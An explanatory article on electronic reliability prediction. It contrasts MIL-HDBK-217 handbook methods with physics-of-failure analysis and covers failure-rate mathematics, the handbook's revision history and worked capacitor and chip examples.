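# Physics of failure and handbook methods in reliability prediction

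## Failure rates and the two ways of predicting them

Reliability prediction means estimating how often a product will fail before anyone has seen it fail. Engineers have done this in two ways for electronic equipment since the 1960s. In a *handbook prediction*, they take a failure rate for each part from published tables fitted to records of past failures, adjust it for the conditions of use, and add up the results. The best-known handbook is the US military's MIL-HDBK-217. In *physics of failure*, they start from the processes that damage a part, such as corrosion or the slow cracking of solder, and calculate how long the part can withstand them. Both methods are still used. The Aerospace Corporation's *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic Parts* (2025) covers several handbooks, and NASA published a guide to physics of failure in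 2024. The same choice arises for learned systems such as large language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data, but these systems have neither long field records nor agreed failure mechanisms.

### Why anyone wants the figure early

A manufacturer has to set a new product's price, warranty and stock of spare parts before the product has any service record. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives financial reasons for predicting reliability. Warranty repairs are a major expense, spares and repair staff have to match future failures, and a supplier that misses a reliability target may owe its customer a contractual penalty. Buyers mostly want predictions so they can compare products, such as two radios offered to the same specification before either exists. According to the trade magazine Electronics Cooling,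 advocates of a common handbook argued that buyers would find it difficult to compare designs if every supplier predicted from its own data.

Designers want a predicted failure rate so they can change the design while changes are cheap. *NASA Methodology for Physics of Failure-Based Reliability Assessments Handbook* (Lindsey, 2024) gives the example of an analysis that shows heat distorting an assembly until a connection is lost, so the engineer can choose another material before anyone buys or makes the part. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) traces the demand for such predictions to the electronic tubes of the Second World War, which were the most failure-prone components of their day. Once specifications included reliability, engineers needed a way to estimate it before they built and tested anything.

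Engineers still need to predict failure rates when they can test a prototype. The precision of a measured failure rate depends on the number of failures, not the number of units on test, so in NIST's example, a test in which 5 out of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 out of 1,000 do. Tests therefore provide less information about more reliable parts. A good memory chip, for example, will hardly ever fail in a test that a company can afford. Handbooks get around this by using past failures of similar parts, and physics of failure does so by analyzing the damage that makes a part fail.

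### The basic quantities

Suppose that a large batch of identical parts starts work at the same moment. The *reliability function* $R(t)$ is the probability that a part is still working at time $t$, or equally the fraction of the batch that survives to $t$. The fraction that has failed is $F(t) = 1 - R(t)$, and the slope of $F$ is the density of failures, $f(t)$. The *failure rate*, or hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that a part still working at $t$ fails in the next instant:

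$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{R(t)} = -\frac{d}{dt}\ln R(t)$$

Dividing by $R(t)$ takes the dead parts out of the count, so that only survivors matter. NIST compares the failure rate to the reading on a car's speedometer, which holds for this instant and may be different at the next. Anyone who knows the failure rate at every age can recover the reliability function from it:

$$R(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

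To estimate a failure rate from data, engineers divide the number of failures by the *device-hours*, the total hours run by all units. *MTBF – Misinterpreted and Misused*, an article on the trade site Reliabilityweb, gives an example in which ten units are tested for ten hours. Two fail at five hours and eight finish, so the total is 8 × 10 + 2 × 5 = 90 device-hours, and the failure rate is 2/90, or about 0.022 per hour. (Using 100 device-hours, as if the two failed units had kept running, is apparently a common mistake in industry.) The 0.022 figure is an average over the test, and it equals the failure rate at every age only if the rate does not change with age.

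Real parts fail far less often than this, so the electronics industry measures failure rates in *FIT*, where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. A part rated at 100 FIT has a failure rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour. Ten thousand such parts running for a year accumulate about 88 million device-hours and should produce about nine failures.

*MTBF*, the mean time between failures, is the total running time divided by the number of failures. It is 45 hours in the small test above and ten million hours for the 100 FIT part. Strictly, the term applies to repairable equipment. The US Defense Department's general handbook on reliability design, *MIL-HDBK-338B* (1998), uses a separate term, mean time to failure, for non-repairable items. In everyday use, MTBF covers both.

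#### The exponential distribution

If the failure rate has the same value $\lambda$ at every age, lifetimes follow an *exponential distribution*:

$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \text{MTBF} = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

One number then describes the whole life of the part. In an example from *MIL-HDBK-338B*, an airborne fire-control system has a mean time to failure of 10 hours, so its chance of completing a 3-hour mission without failure is $e^{-0.3}$, or 74 percent. The distribution is memoryless, so a system that has already run for a thousand hours has the same chance as a new one. Only $e^{-1}$, or about 37 percent, of units last as long as the mean time to failure.

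The constant failure rate has a further convenience, which matters a great deal for handbooks. Take a system that stops when any one of its parts stops, and assume that the parts fail independently. The reliability of the system is the product of the reliabilities of the parts, and $e^{-\lambda_1 t}$ times $e^{-\lambda_2 t}$ is $e^{-(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)t}$. Failure rates therefore add, and a parts list becomes a sum. (*MIL-HDBK-338B* describes this property as the sum of exponential lifetimes being exponential, which is wrong. It is the shortest of several exponential lifetimes that is exponential, and the system dies with its first part.)

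#### The Weibull distribution

Many things do not fail at a constant rate, and for these engineers most often turn to the *Weibull distribution*, which has a second parameter:

$$R(t) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\beta}\right], \qquad h(t) = \frac{\beta}{\eta}\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\beta - 1}$$

Here $\eta$ is the *characteristic life*, the age by which 63.2 percent of the population has failed, whatever the value of $\beta$. The *shape parameter* $\beta$ sets how the failure rate moves with age:

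- Below 1, the failure rate falls. Weak units drop out early and leave the sturdier ones behind.
- At 1, the formula reduces to the exponential distribution, with a constant failure rate of $1/\eta$.
- Above 1, the failure rate rises, which is what wear produces. At 2 it rises in a straight line, and at higher values it rises ever more steeply.

NIST gives the example of a car fuel pump with $\beta$ = 1.5 and $\eta$ = 8,000 hours. A pump that runs 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours after five years, and $1 - \exp(-0.5^{1.5})$ is 0.298, so about 30 percent of pumps fail within that time. An exponential distribution with the same characteristic life would give 39 percent. It would also have a constant failure rate, whereas the failure rate of these pumps is more than twice as high after five years as after one.

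### The bathtub curve

To plot how a failure rate changes over a product's life, an engineer counts the units working at the start of each month and multiplies that count by the 720 hours in the month, then divides the number of units that fail during the month by the result. The curve is usually drawn in the shape of a bathtub's cross-section.

The curve starts high and drops quickly, typically over several weeks to a few months. These *early failures* come from manufacturing defects, assembly errors and flawed materials, and the rate falls as the defective units leave the population. The rate then stays level for most of the useful life. *Failure Rate*, an IEEE reference page, attributes failures in this phase to external stresses and unanticipated events. In the last phase, *wear-out*, fatigue, corrosion and other accumulated damage push the rate up again. The Weibull shape parameter $\beta$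 is below 1 in the first phase, equal to 1 in the second and above 1 in the third. NIST reports that a wide variety of mechanical and electronic products have repeatedly shown this pattern, although critics of the handbooks deny that the failure rate of electronics is constant.

A constant failure rate can describe only the level stretch. *MIL-HDBK-338B* therefore recommends the exponential distribution for items whose failure rate changes little with age, and for equipment that the maker has already run for a while to weed out early failures (burn-in).

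### Why an MTBF is not a lifetime

Reliability methods began with the life and maritime insurers of the nineteenth century, and human deaths still illustrate most clearly what an MTBF means. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 51,738 deaths in 2025 among Americans aged 25 to 34, based on provisional data. That is 111.1 deaths per 100,000 people per year, or one death for every 900 person-years. A young American adult therefore has an "MTBF" of 900 years, although life expectancy in the United States was 79.0 years in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Statistics.

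The 900-year MTBF is calculated correctly and works well for the ages it describes. It gives a probability of $e^{-10/900}$, or about 99 percent, of living from 25 to 35. It gives wrong predictions when the same death rate is applied to ages where it no longer holds. If the rate stayed constant, 92 percent of 25-year-olds would live to be 100. The actual death rate among people aged 85 and over is 12,787.5 per 100,000, which corresponds to an MTBF of less than eight years.

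The 100 FIT part from earlier has an MTBF of about 1,140 years in this sense. A buyer can use this figure to estimate how many failures to expect from a large number of such parts while their failure rate stays constant. It doesn't show when the parts will wear out, which could be after five years or fifty. Many people in industry, including some reliability engineers, misread a predicted MTBF as an average operating life, according to the Reliabilityweb article.

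### Failure modes and failure mechanisms

A *failure mode* is the form a failure takes, such as a short circuit or a fracture. A *failure mechanism* is the physical, chemical, electrical or thermal process that causes it.

An open circuit is a break in a path that should conduct, and it can have different causes. In the thin metal lines of a chip, one cause is *electromigration*, in which the current drives metal ions along the line towards the positive end until a gap opens. High temperature and high current density speed this up. On a circuit board, an open circuit can also develop when a solder joint cracks after the equipment has warmed up and cooled down many times. The failure mode is the same in both cases, and a technician with a meter would record the same fault, but the remedies differ. Lowering the current density slows electromigration, while reducing solder cracking requires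 fewer or smaller swings in temperature. An engineer cannot tell which remedy to try from a field record that lists only "open circuit".

### What the two sides disagree about

Handbook methods predict failure rates from counted failures. Quanterion's *Electronic Parts Reliability Data* (2024), a commercial dataset, holds 1.2 million field failure-rate records, which the company offers as a surrogate for analysts who have no better data. Handbooks condense such records into tables and formulas. The user lists the parts, with their quality and operating environment and, later in the design, their temperatures and electrical stresses. The handbook method then gives a constant failure rate for each part, from which the user can calculate an MTBF for the equipment. A rough prediction needs no design detail, so it can be used in a bid. Proponents of handbooks argue that physics of failure cannot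 provide such an early prediction, because its models need a detailed stress analysis, which nobody can do properly before a design exists. Peter and colleagues recount that when engineers proposed such models for MIL-HDBK-217, critics objected that they were too complex and unrealistic. Commercial secrecy was also an obstacle, because later models required figures that manufacturers prefer not to disclose, such as the density of defects on a chip.

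Hendricks, George and colleagues, in *Physics-of-failure (PoF) methodology for electronic reliability*, say that a physics-based prediction requires an analyst to establish the stresses that the environment will impose and the modes, locations and mechanisms of failure within the product. Models then estimate a time to failure for each mechanism, which gives a life expectancy and a ranking of what is likely to break first. In this view, handbooks can supply neither because they ignore how parts fail. Peter and colleagues would use handbooks only where the failure rate is roughly constant, and Gaonkar (2021) finds that even FIDES, a newer European handbook, omits the materials and geometry of the components. These three works all come from the University of Maryland, where Michael Pecht, a co-author of two of them and supervisor of the third, has long argued against the handbooks, so they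 are closer to one source than to three independent ones. Lindsey, in a guide for NASA, is more accepting of handbooks. She warns that no single physics model can be assumed to capture everything that might make an item fail, and she allows analysts to combine physics results with handbook rates.

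## How MIL-HDBK-217 was written, revised and left unrevised after 1995

A handbook based on past failures is useful only while the parts in its records resemble the parts in new designs. Electronic parts change substantially within a few years, and most revisions of MIL-HDBK-217 were attempts to catch up with newer parts. The US Defense Department last changed the handbook's failure rates in February 1995 and confirmed in 2022 that the same edition was still valid.

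### From vacuum tubes to the first edition

Electronic tube failures in the Second World War led to a series of studies and ad hoc groups, one of which concluded that manufacturers should test the reliability of components before full-scale production. In the 1950s the Navy paid several laboratories, including Bell Labs, to investigate tubes. In November 1956 RCA, a major tube manufacturer, published formulas for component failure rates as TR-1100, *Reliability Stress Analysis for Electronic Equipment*. The *RADC Reliability Notebook* followed in October 1959, according to Electronics Cooling. RADC was the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State that later became Rome Laboratory.

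Histories disagree about when the first edition of MIL-HDBK-217 came out and who wrote it. *MIL-HDBK-217 Revision Status* (2008), a briefing from NSWC Crane, the Navy center now responsible for the handbook, gives 1961 and credits Rome Laboratory. *Revamping MIL-HDBK-217* (2008), by the Boeing engineer Lori Bechtold, also gives 1961, while other accounts give 1962. Peter and colleagues trace the handbook to the Navy's tube studies and say RADC took it over only for the third edition, 217B, so the Navy seems more likely to have written the first.

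Analysts originally fitted a line through field failure data and took a single failure rate from it. In 217A, the edition of December 1965, every monolithic integrated circuit (a circuit made on one piece of silicon) had the same rate of 0.4 failures per million hours, which is 400 FIT, or an MTBF of about 285 years. The rate did not depend on the manufacturer, the materials, the power or the environment, which Electronics Cooling takes as a sign that the military cared more about standardization than accuracy. This criticism is a little unfair, since integrated circuits had been on sale for only about four years and there cannot have been much field data for fitting more detailed rates.

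In *Reliability Prediction*, Koppenhaver (1964) reviewed eight or nine years of progress and found that predictions were too inaccurate for the demands placed on them and that the basic failure-rate data lacked precision. His proposed remedies included a standard benchmark for failure-rate data and an evaluation of variations in manufacturing processes.

### How contracts drove out other data

Military contracts often cited MIL-HDBK-217, and these contractors had little freedom to use other figures, even results from their own experiments. Peter and colleagues report that all predictions soon came from the handbook and that other sources of failure rates gradually disappeared. A company has little reason to pay for life tests if its customer will accept only the published rate.

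This suited buyers who wanted to compare bids, but it also removed the most obvious check on the tables, a rival set of failure rates. Without one, an outdated rate can stay in use for a long time before anyone has the evidence to challenge it. In the 1980s the telephone and car industries adapted the handbook for their own equipment but kept its basic approach, so their standards were not an independent check.

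### Why mechanism models stayed out of 217B

Physics of failure was an alternative almost from the start. RADC and the IIT Research Institute sponsored the first symposium on the subject, which IEEE's record of *Physics of Failure in Electronics* (1962) lists as held in Chicago on 26 and 27 September 1962. Bernstein and Nicholls (2013), in *Celebrating fifty years of physics of failure*, date the concept to its introduction by RADC that year. Two months after the symposium, the trade weekly Electronics (1962) ran a special report on reliability. In the report's summary, the magazine described reliability, a vague concept ten years earlier, as a quantitative design technique based on statistics, and argued that new demands now required research into the structure of components and materials. The symposium became a series, and Goldberg and Vaccaro (1966) had reached the fourth volume of *Physics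 of Failure in Electronics* by June 1966.

The laboratory that took charge of the handbook for 217B had also sponsored the main alternative to it, but the two kinds of work gradually became separate. Systems engineers set reliability targets, divided them among subsystems and predicted whether a design would meet them, while physics-of-failure researchers identified and modeled the causes of failure. The critics who found physics-based models too complex prevailed. For the July 1973 edition, the Air Force took models from RCA and Boeing and simplified them to follow the exponential distribution.

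Peter and colleagues call the rejection poor engineering practice because nobody fully evaluated the physics-based models first. But the objection about complexity had some merit. A handbook has to work for every part in a radar, and its users often know little more about a part than its type, its rating and where it will operate. A model of metal migration in a chip also needs the dimensions of the metal lines and the current through them. Users can add up constant failure rates over a parts list, which they can't do with times to failure for individual mechanisms.

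The same difficulty arose again in the late 1980s. Analysts had measured a chip's complexity by its number of gates or transistors, but these numbers grew too large to work as a measure. The replacement models needed figures that manufacturers kept secret, including the *yield* (the fraction of manufactured chips that work), so these models were not added to the handbook either.

### The memory chip with an MTBF of 13 seconds

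The handbook's best-known failure involved memory chips. Its formula covered chips of about 4,000 bits (4K). When 64K chips became common, someone put the larger number into the formula, and it gave an MTBF of 13 seconds. The crude single rate in 217A had implied an MTBF nearly 700 million times as long.

A 64K chip has 16 times as many bits as a 4K chip. If the predicted failure rate had risen only in proportion to the number of bits, the formula would have given the 4K chip an MTBF of 208 seconds, or about three and a half minutes, which could not have matched field data. The predicted rate must therefore have risen much faster than the number of bits. A steep curve may closely fit the data over the range engineers have records for and still be badly wrong beyond it. The formula included nothing about how memory cells fail that could have limited this error.

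Accounts differ on which edition was at fault. Electronics Cooling attributes the fault to 217B, while the table of revisions in Peter and colleagues lists the case beside 217C, the April 1979 edition, with the comment that the fix for memory was inadequate. The two accounts are consistent if the formula came from 217B and 217C was the attempt to repair it.

The dates of the editions show how long engineers had to wait for such repairs:

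| Edition | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 217A | December 1965 | One failure rate for all monolithic integrated circuits |
| 217B | July 1973 | RCA and Boeing models, simplified to a constant failure rate |
| 217C | April 1979 | Partial repair of the memory model |
| 217D | January 1982 | No technical change in format |
| 217E | October 1987 | No technical change in format |
| 217F | 2 December 1991 | New models for nine classes of microcircuit |
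| 217F, Notice 1 | 10 July 1992 | Corrections of typographical errors |
| 217F, Notice 2 | 28 February 1995 | New models for surface-mounted parts, and a ban on citing the handbook as a requirement |

Years could pass between a device's release and the next edition of the handbook, which came more than seven years after 217A and almost six years after 217B. The five revisions from 217B to 217F took 26 years, an average of just over five years each, though Electronics Cooling puts the usual interval at about seven. A new edition did not necessarily cover every device already on the market. Manufacturers were selling the insulated-gate bipolar transistor, a switch for high-power circuits, in the 1980s, but the 1995 edition has no section for it. Peter and colleagues mistakenly list it among the devices that had not been invented when the handbook was last revised.

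### Why the evidence arrives late

Slow committees account for only part of the delay, because reliable parts fail too rarely to provide quick evidence.

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to demonstrate, at 90 percent confidence, that a part's failure rate is no higher than 10 FIT, or $10^{-8}$ per hour. If the rate $\lambda$ is constant, the probability of seeing no failures in $T$ device-hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The test has to be long enough that a part with a rate of exactly 10 FIT would get through it without a failure only one time in ten:

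$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.1, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 10}{\lambda} = \frac{2.303}{10^{-8}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{device-hours}$$

Ten thousand units running day and night accumulate 87.6 million device-hours a year, so the test takes 2.6 years if nothing fails. A single failure raises the requirement to about 389 million device-hours, or 4.4 years. If the manufacturer replaces its product every two years, the part will be off the market before the test ends. The encyclopedia article *Reliability engineering* states that chip density doubled about every 18 months in the 1990s. At that pace, new chips would be more than three times as dense at the end of the 2.6-year test as at the beginning.

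The more reliable a part is, the more testing it takes to demonstrate its failure rate. Demonstrating the 400 FIT of 217A in the same way would take 5.8 million device-hours, which 10,000 units can accumulate in 24 days. Demonstrating 10 FIT would take 40 times as much testing. According to the same article, the failure rates of many components fell by a factor of ten in the 1980s alone, so the testing needed to confirm a rate grew tenfold while the time available for it was shrinking.

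A manufacturer can shorten the test by raising the temperature or voltage, but then it needs a model to convert the result to normal operating conditions. It can also use data from large numbers of units in service. A million units running continuously accumulate 230 million device-hours in just under ten days, provided that someone records the hours and reports the failures. Few military systems exist in such numbers. A handbook also needs records from several manufacturers and environments, and its compilers have to fit the formulas and agree on a text before anyone can use the results.

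### The 1991 edition and the end of the requirement

The cover of 217F, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), is dated 2 December 1991, and the only change in 1995 was Notice 2, in February. Peter and colleagues mistakenly date 217F to December 1995, which makes the microcircuit models look four years newer than they are.

The compilers made a serious attempt to catch up in the 1991 edition. They added models for logic chips with up to 60,000 gates, 32-bit microprocessors and memories of up to a million bits, along with a separate model for chips above 60,000 gates. They also revised the complexity factors to reflect the improved reliability of newer devices and cut the number of environments from 27 to 14. But chips were bound to outgrow these limits, because density that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of 16 in six years, the same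 increase as from 4K to 64K.

Meanwhile, the Defense Department changed how it bought equipment. Secretary of Defense William Perry wanted better access to commercial technology. In his memorandum *Specifications & Standards* (29 June 1994), he told the military services to specify the performance they needed. If that was not practicable, they were to use a non-government standard. They could use military specifications and standards only as a last resort, with a waiver. Program managers were to treat management and manufacturing standards as guidance.

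MIL-HDBK-217 was a prime target of the reform, although Perry did not name it. Peter and colleagues quote a 1998 history that calls the handbook the only standard identified for priority action, on the grounds that it obstructed commercial processes and raised costs. Its quality factor, which multiplies the predicted failure rate, may help to explain this. According to Bechtold, the factor for commercial-grade integrated circuits in Notice 2 is 10, so choosing such a chip made the predicted failure rate ten times as high as it would be with a factor of 1. An industry group that included Boeing, Honeywell and Raytheon later proposed a factor of 1, because its members had seen commercial parts improve relative to military ones since 1995. For some discrete components, field experience suggested that even 1 was too pessimistic.

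Notice 2 appeared eight months after the memorandum. Before it was printed, the chairman of the Defense Standards Improvement Council, which coordinated the reform of military standards, ordered Rome Laboratory to put a warning across the cover in big, bold, black capitals. The 1991 cover had no such warning. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995) reproduces the order. The handbook was now for guidance only and was not to be cited as a requirement. According to the foreword, if a contract cited it as one anyway, "the contractor does not have to comply."

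This removed the legal force that had driven out other data but did not withdraw the handbook. The stated purpose of Notice 2 is still to provide a common basis for predictions during military acquisition programs, and a contractor may use the handbook if both sides accept it.

According to Electronics Cooling, the Army went further by canceling the use of MIL-HDBK-217 in its specifications and developing its own handbook, 179A, which recommends the best commercial practices, including physics of failure. The reliability paragraph in the 2018 edition of Army Regulation 70-1, the U.S. Army's *Army Acquisition Policy*, does not mention MIL-HDBK-217 and refers readers to a separate regulation, AR 702-19, for the Army's reliability program. The Army has since issued a newer edition of AR 70-1, *Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2023).

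### The attempt at revision G

After Notice 2, the Defense Department stopped updating the handbook and looked to industry for newer methods. Responsibility for it passed from the Air Force to the Navy's Crane center in February 2001. Many companies kept using the old tables, but Bechtold found that most had developed their own adjustment factors, so customers could no longer compare one supplier's prediction with another's. The handbook was losing its main advantage, which was standardization.

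The first response was a stopgap set of common corrections, which a working group of VITA, a trade association for makers of embedded computers, began to agree on in 2004. These became the VITA 51 specifications. Bechtold, who chaired the group, said a correction did not need a completely rigorous derivation, as long as the resulting numbers made sense and companies could standardize on them.

In September 2007 the Defense Standardization Program Office formally asked Crane to produce a full revision, MIL-HDBK-217G, and work began that December on a two-year schedule. The working group planned to update the data to match current parts but leave the models generally intact, so that the new edition would look and work like the old one. Crane received 130 completed questionnaires, and 45 people volunteered for the group. One person would take charge of each section and revise it as they thought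 best.

Data was the top priority. Crane appealed for field returns and test results in newsletters and at conferences, and the Reliability Information Analysis Center, a Defense Department contractor, was to remove anything that identified the source. Unlike in the 1960s, the revision depended on companies volunteering data they had commercial reasons to keep private.

A second phase was to run alongside the first and consider what should follow revision G. Its agenda included the failure mechanisms of current technology, the subject the Air Force had left out 35 years earlier in 217B.

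Crane hoped to finish revision G by the end of 2009, but it never replaced 217F. Intertek Inform's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022) lists a one-page validation notice for revision F from 2022 and gives its status as current. A validation notice keeps a document in force without changing its contents, so the handbook's failure rates are still those of 1991 and 1995. It also still has sections on vacuum tubes and magnetic bubble memories. According to Peter and colleagues, the smallest features on a chip measured about 500 nanometers at the time of the last update, compared with 22 nanometers on the commercial processors they cited in 2015. A 22-nanometer feature takes up roughly one five-hundredth of the area.

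### Who still uses it

Starting in 2004, Crane surveyed 1,900 commercial electronic items that the military could buy off the shelf. It found no published MTBF for 522 of them. Another 941 had an MTBF but no traceable source for it. The remaining 437 had an MTBF that a buyer could trace to a method, and that method was MIL-HDBK-217 for 167 of them.

Bechtold reports these 167 items as 38 percent of the traceable predictions, and Crane concluded that the handbook was still a primary source of MTBF figures. They make up less than 9 percent of all the items, though the true share could be much higher, since some of the 941 untraceable figures may also have come from the handbook. The survey is also almost two decades old. Its most worrying result for a buyer is that more than two-thirds of the published MTBFs had no traceable source.

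Crane also reported that a majority of practitioners still used MIL-HDBK-217 and wanted to continue, and that most of the users it surveyed wanted a revision. It favored revising the handbook partly to keep a relatively simple method of prediction. Peter and colleagues found that methods derived from the handbook were still used in industry in 2013, but they opposed any update, arguing that it would prolong a mistaken approach. Their critique is an appendix to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), which takes a similar view of the method and calls its predictions highly misleading. Pecht is the lead author of two of the three papers that *Reliability Growth* cites to criticize the method, so its verdict is not fully independent.

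## How a handbook turns a parts list into a failure rate

The procedure in MIL-HDBK-217 comes in two versions, which differ in how much the analyst has to know about the design.

### Parts count and parts stress

*Parts count* is the version for bids and early design. The analyst needs only the number of parts of each type, their quality level and the environment in which the equipment will work. A table gives a generic failure rate $\lambda_g$ for each type of part in each environment, and the prediction is

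$$\lambda = \sum_i N_i\,\lambda_{g,i}\,\pi_{Q,i}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of parts of type $i$ and $\pi_Q$ is the quality factor. Microcircuits have a further multiplier, the learning factor $\pi_L$, which is 2 for a chip that has just gone into production and falls to 1 after two years.

Designers use *parts stress* later, when they know the temperature and electrical load of each part. Each type of part has its own formula, usually a *base failure rate* $\lambda_b$ multiplied by several *pi factors*. According to the Department of Defense, parts count usually gives a higher failure rate than parts stress.

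Both versions add up the failure rates of the parts, which treats the equipment as a series system, meaning that it fails when any part fails. In a parts stress prediction, the analyst also adds rates for the circuit board and its solder joints and for each connector between boards, but counts the failure rate of the wire between connectors as zero. If the design includes backup units, the sum is not the system's failure rate, and the analyst needs to model the redundancy separately. According to the handbook's checklist for reviewers, many predictions leave out some of the parts and are therefore too optimistic.

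### A ceramic capacitor, factor by factor

The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programs, worked through an imaginary circuit card for a satellite in low Earth orbit in its guidelines of October 2024. One of the parts is a commercial ceramic chip capacitor of 10 microfarads. The handbook's formula for capacitors is

$$\lambda_p = \lambda_b\,\pi_T\,\pi_C\,\pi_V\,\pi_{SR}\,\pi_Q\,\pi_E$$

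| Term | What it represents | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_b$ | Type of capacitor | 0.0020 failures per million hours | Table entry for ceramic chips |
| $\pi_T$ | Temperature | 2.655 | Arrhenius formula, activation energy 0.35 eV, equal to 1 at 25°C |
| $\pi_C$ | Capacitance | 1.230 | $C^{0.09}$, with $C$ in microfarads |
| $\pi_V$ | Voltage stress | 1.072 | $(S/0.6)^3 + 1$, at $S$ = 25 percent of rated voltage |
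| $\pi_{SR}$ | Resistance in the circuit | 1 | Matters only for some tantalum capacitors |
| $\pi_Q$ | Quality | 0.1 | A later correction to the handbook |
| $\pi_E$ | Environment | 0.5 | Table entry for space flight |

The product is 0.00035 failures per million hours, or 0.350 FIT. (The temperature factor is slightly off. The guidelines put the capacitor at 47°C, for which the formula gives 2.55, and 2.655 is the value for 48°C.)

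Most of these values are close to 1, but the tables they come from cover very different ranges. In the Department of Defense's 1995 edition, the temperature factor for this type of capacitor runs from 0.79 at 20°C to 56 at 150°C. The environment factor runs from 0.5 in orbit to 570 for electronics fired from a cannon. The quality factor has the widest range, from 0.001 for the best military grade to 10 for commercial parts, so the choice of grade alone can change the prediction by a factor of 10,000.

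With the old commercial factor of 10, the same capacitor would have a predicted rate of 35 FIT, a hundred times as high. The Aerospace Corporation used 0.1 because the capacitor meets an automotive test standard, and it counted such parts as having an "enhanced pedigree". VITA 51.1, one of the industry corrections to the handbook, suggests 0.1 for parts with that label. The guidelines call these pedigree labels subjective and advise each organization to write its own definitions, so another company might not give this capacitor the label that lowers its predicted rate a hundredfold.

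The card also has a military-grade capacitor of 1 microfarad, with a quality factor of 0.03 and a predicted failure rate of 0.085 FIT. A multiplier of 0.884, meant to reflect improvements in parts since the handbook's data were collected, lowers this to 0.076 FIT. Equation 8 in the guidelines misprints the quality factor as 0.300, which would make the result of that last step ten times too high, but the printed answer is correct.

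### Where the factors came from

Peter and colleagues describe how the compilers of such handbooks derive their formulas from field data. The compilers start with failure rates for groups of parts and recorded variables for each group, such as device type, package, screening level, ambient temperature and electrical stress. They first check how strongly each variable correlates with the failure rate. They then run a stepwise multiple linear regression, which adds or removes variables one at a time according to how much they improve the fit. The remaining coefficients supply the pi factors.

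A linear regression adds effects together, whereas the handbook multiplies them. An analyst can get from one to the other by fitting the logarithm of the failure rate:

$$\ln\lambda_p = \ln\lambda_b + \ln\pi_T + \ln\pi_Q + \ln\pi_E + \dots$$

A coefficient of 2.3 for commercial parts, for example, would then become a quality factor of $e^{2.3}$, or about 10.

The temperature factor has the form of the Arrhenius equation, which chemists use for the speed of reactions, so the regression can adjust only its constants. Handbook methods therefore differ less from physics of failure than critics sometimes claim. The Aerospace Corporation describes the capacitor formula as a good physics-of-failure model with outdated base rates.

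#### Records with gaps

Field records are often incomplete but too scarce to discard. Peter and colleagues explain that the analyst can put records that lack, say, a screening level into a category called "missing". The regression then calculates a coefficient for this category as if it were a separate operating condition.

This allows a rough check on the data. Parts of unknown quality are presumably a mixture of good and bad ones, so their coefficient should lie among those of the known grades. If it falls well outside their range, the analyst needs more records to determine the quality factor. But a coefficient that passes the check could still be misleading, because a repair shop that doesn't record the grade of a part may also be careless about recording failures or operating hours.

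Some variables are also hard to separate because they occur together. If buyers put their best parts into the harshest environments, the records contain few low-quality parts in aircraft and few high-quality ones in offices, which leaves little data for separating the effects of quality and environment in the regression. The Aerospace Corporation lists this difficulty among the drawbacks of 217Plus, a successor to the handbook.

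Other multipliers rest on very little data. MIL-HDBK-217 applies to powered equipment, so engineers who needed a failure rate for equipment in storage multiplied the operating rate by 0.03 or 0.1. Peter and colleagues trace the 0.03 to an unpublished study of satellite clocks with 23 failures.

#### What multiplication assumes

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one changes the failure rate by the same proportion regardless of the values of the others. In the capacitor formula, moving a part from a laboratory to a vehicle multiplies its failure rate by 20, whether the part is cold or hot, cheap or expensive.

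Multiplying a part's whole failure rate by a temperature factor is unlikely to be accurate if the part can fail in more than one way. Suppose half of a part's failures come from vibration and half from a chemical process inside it, and a hotter location makes the chemical process three times as fast. The total failure rate doubles, because the rate of vibration failures stays the same, but a handbook formula with a temperature factor of 3 would triple it.

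The formula for microcircuits avoids part of this problem by summing separate terms for the chip and its package. The temperature factor multiplies only the chip term and the environment factor only the package term, but the quality factor still multiplies both.

Errors multiply as well. If six factors are each 25 percent too high, the prediction is 3.8 times too high.

### A USB bridge chip beyond the end of the table

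The imaginary card includes four copies of a commercial chip that connects a USB port to older serial ports. The handbook's formula for this type of chip is

$$\lambda_p = (C_1\,\pi_T + C_2\,\pi_E)\,\pi_Q\,\pi_L$$

where $C_1$ depends on the complexity of the chip and $C_2$ on the type of package and its number of pins. The Aerospace Corporation assumed that the chip has 200,000 logic gates and runs at 46°C. It used 0.245 for temperature, 0.058 for the 64-pin package, 0.5 for space flight, 10 for commercial quality and 1 for a chip that has been in production for more than two years.

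That leaves the complexity factor. The Department of Defense's table for digital chips of this kind starts at 0.010 for up to 100 gates and stops at 0.29 for 30,001 to 60,000 gates. The Aerospace Corporation therefore fitted a straight line to the table and extended it to 200,000 gates, which gave 1.837. This is more than six times the last value in the table, for a little over three times as many gates. The prediction is then

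$$(1.837 \times 0.245 + 0.058 \times 0.5) \times 10 \times 1 \approx 4.79 \text{ failures per million hours}$$

The guidelines give 4,796 FIT, and the small difference comes from rounding. The extrapolated factor accounts for 94 percent of the result.

The result also depends on how the analyst draws the line, because each row of the table covers a range of gate counts and the analyst has to choose one point in each. A line through the lower ends of the ranges gives a factor of 1.83, almost the figure in the guidelines. A line through the upper ends gives 0.93, which would cut the prediction to about 2,570 FIT.

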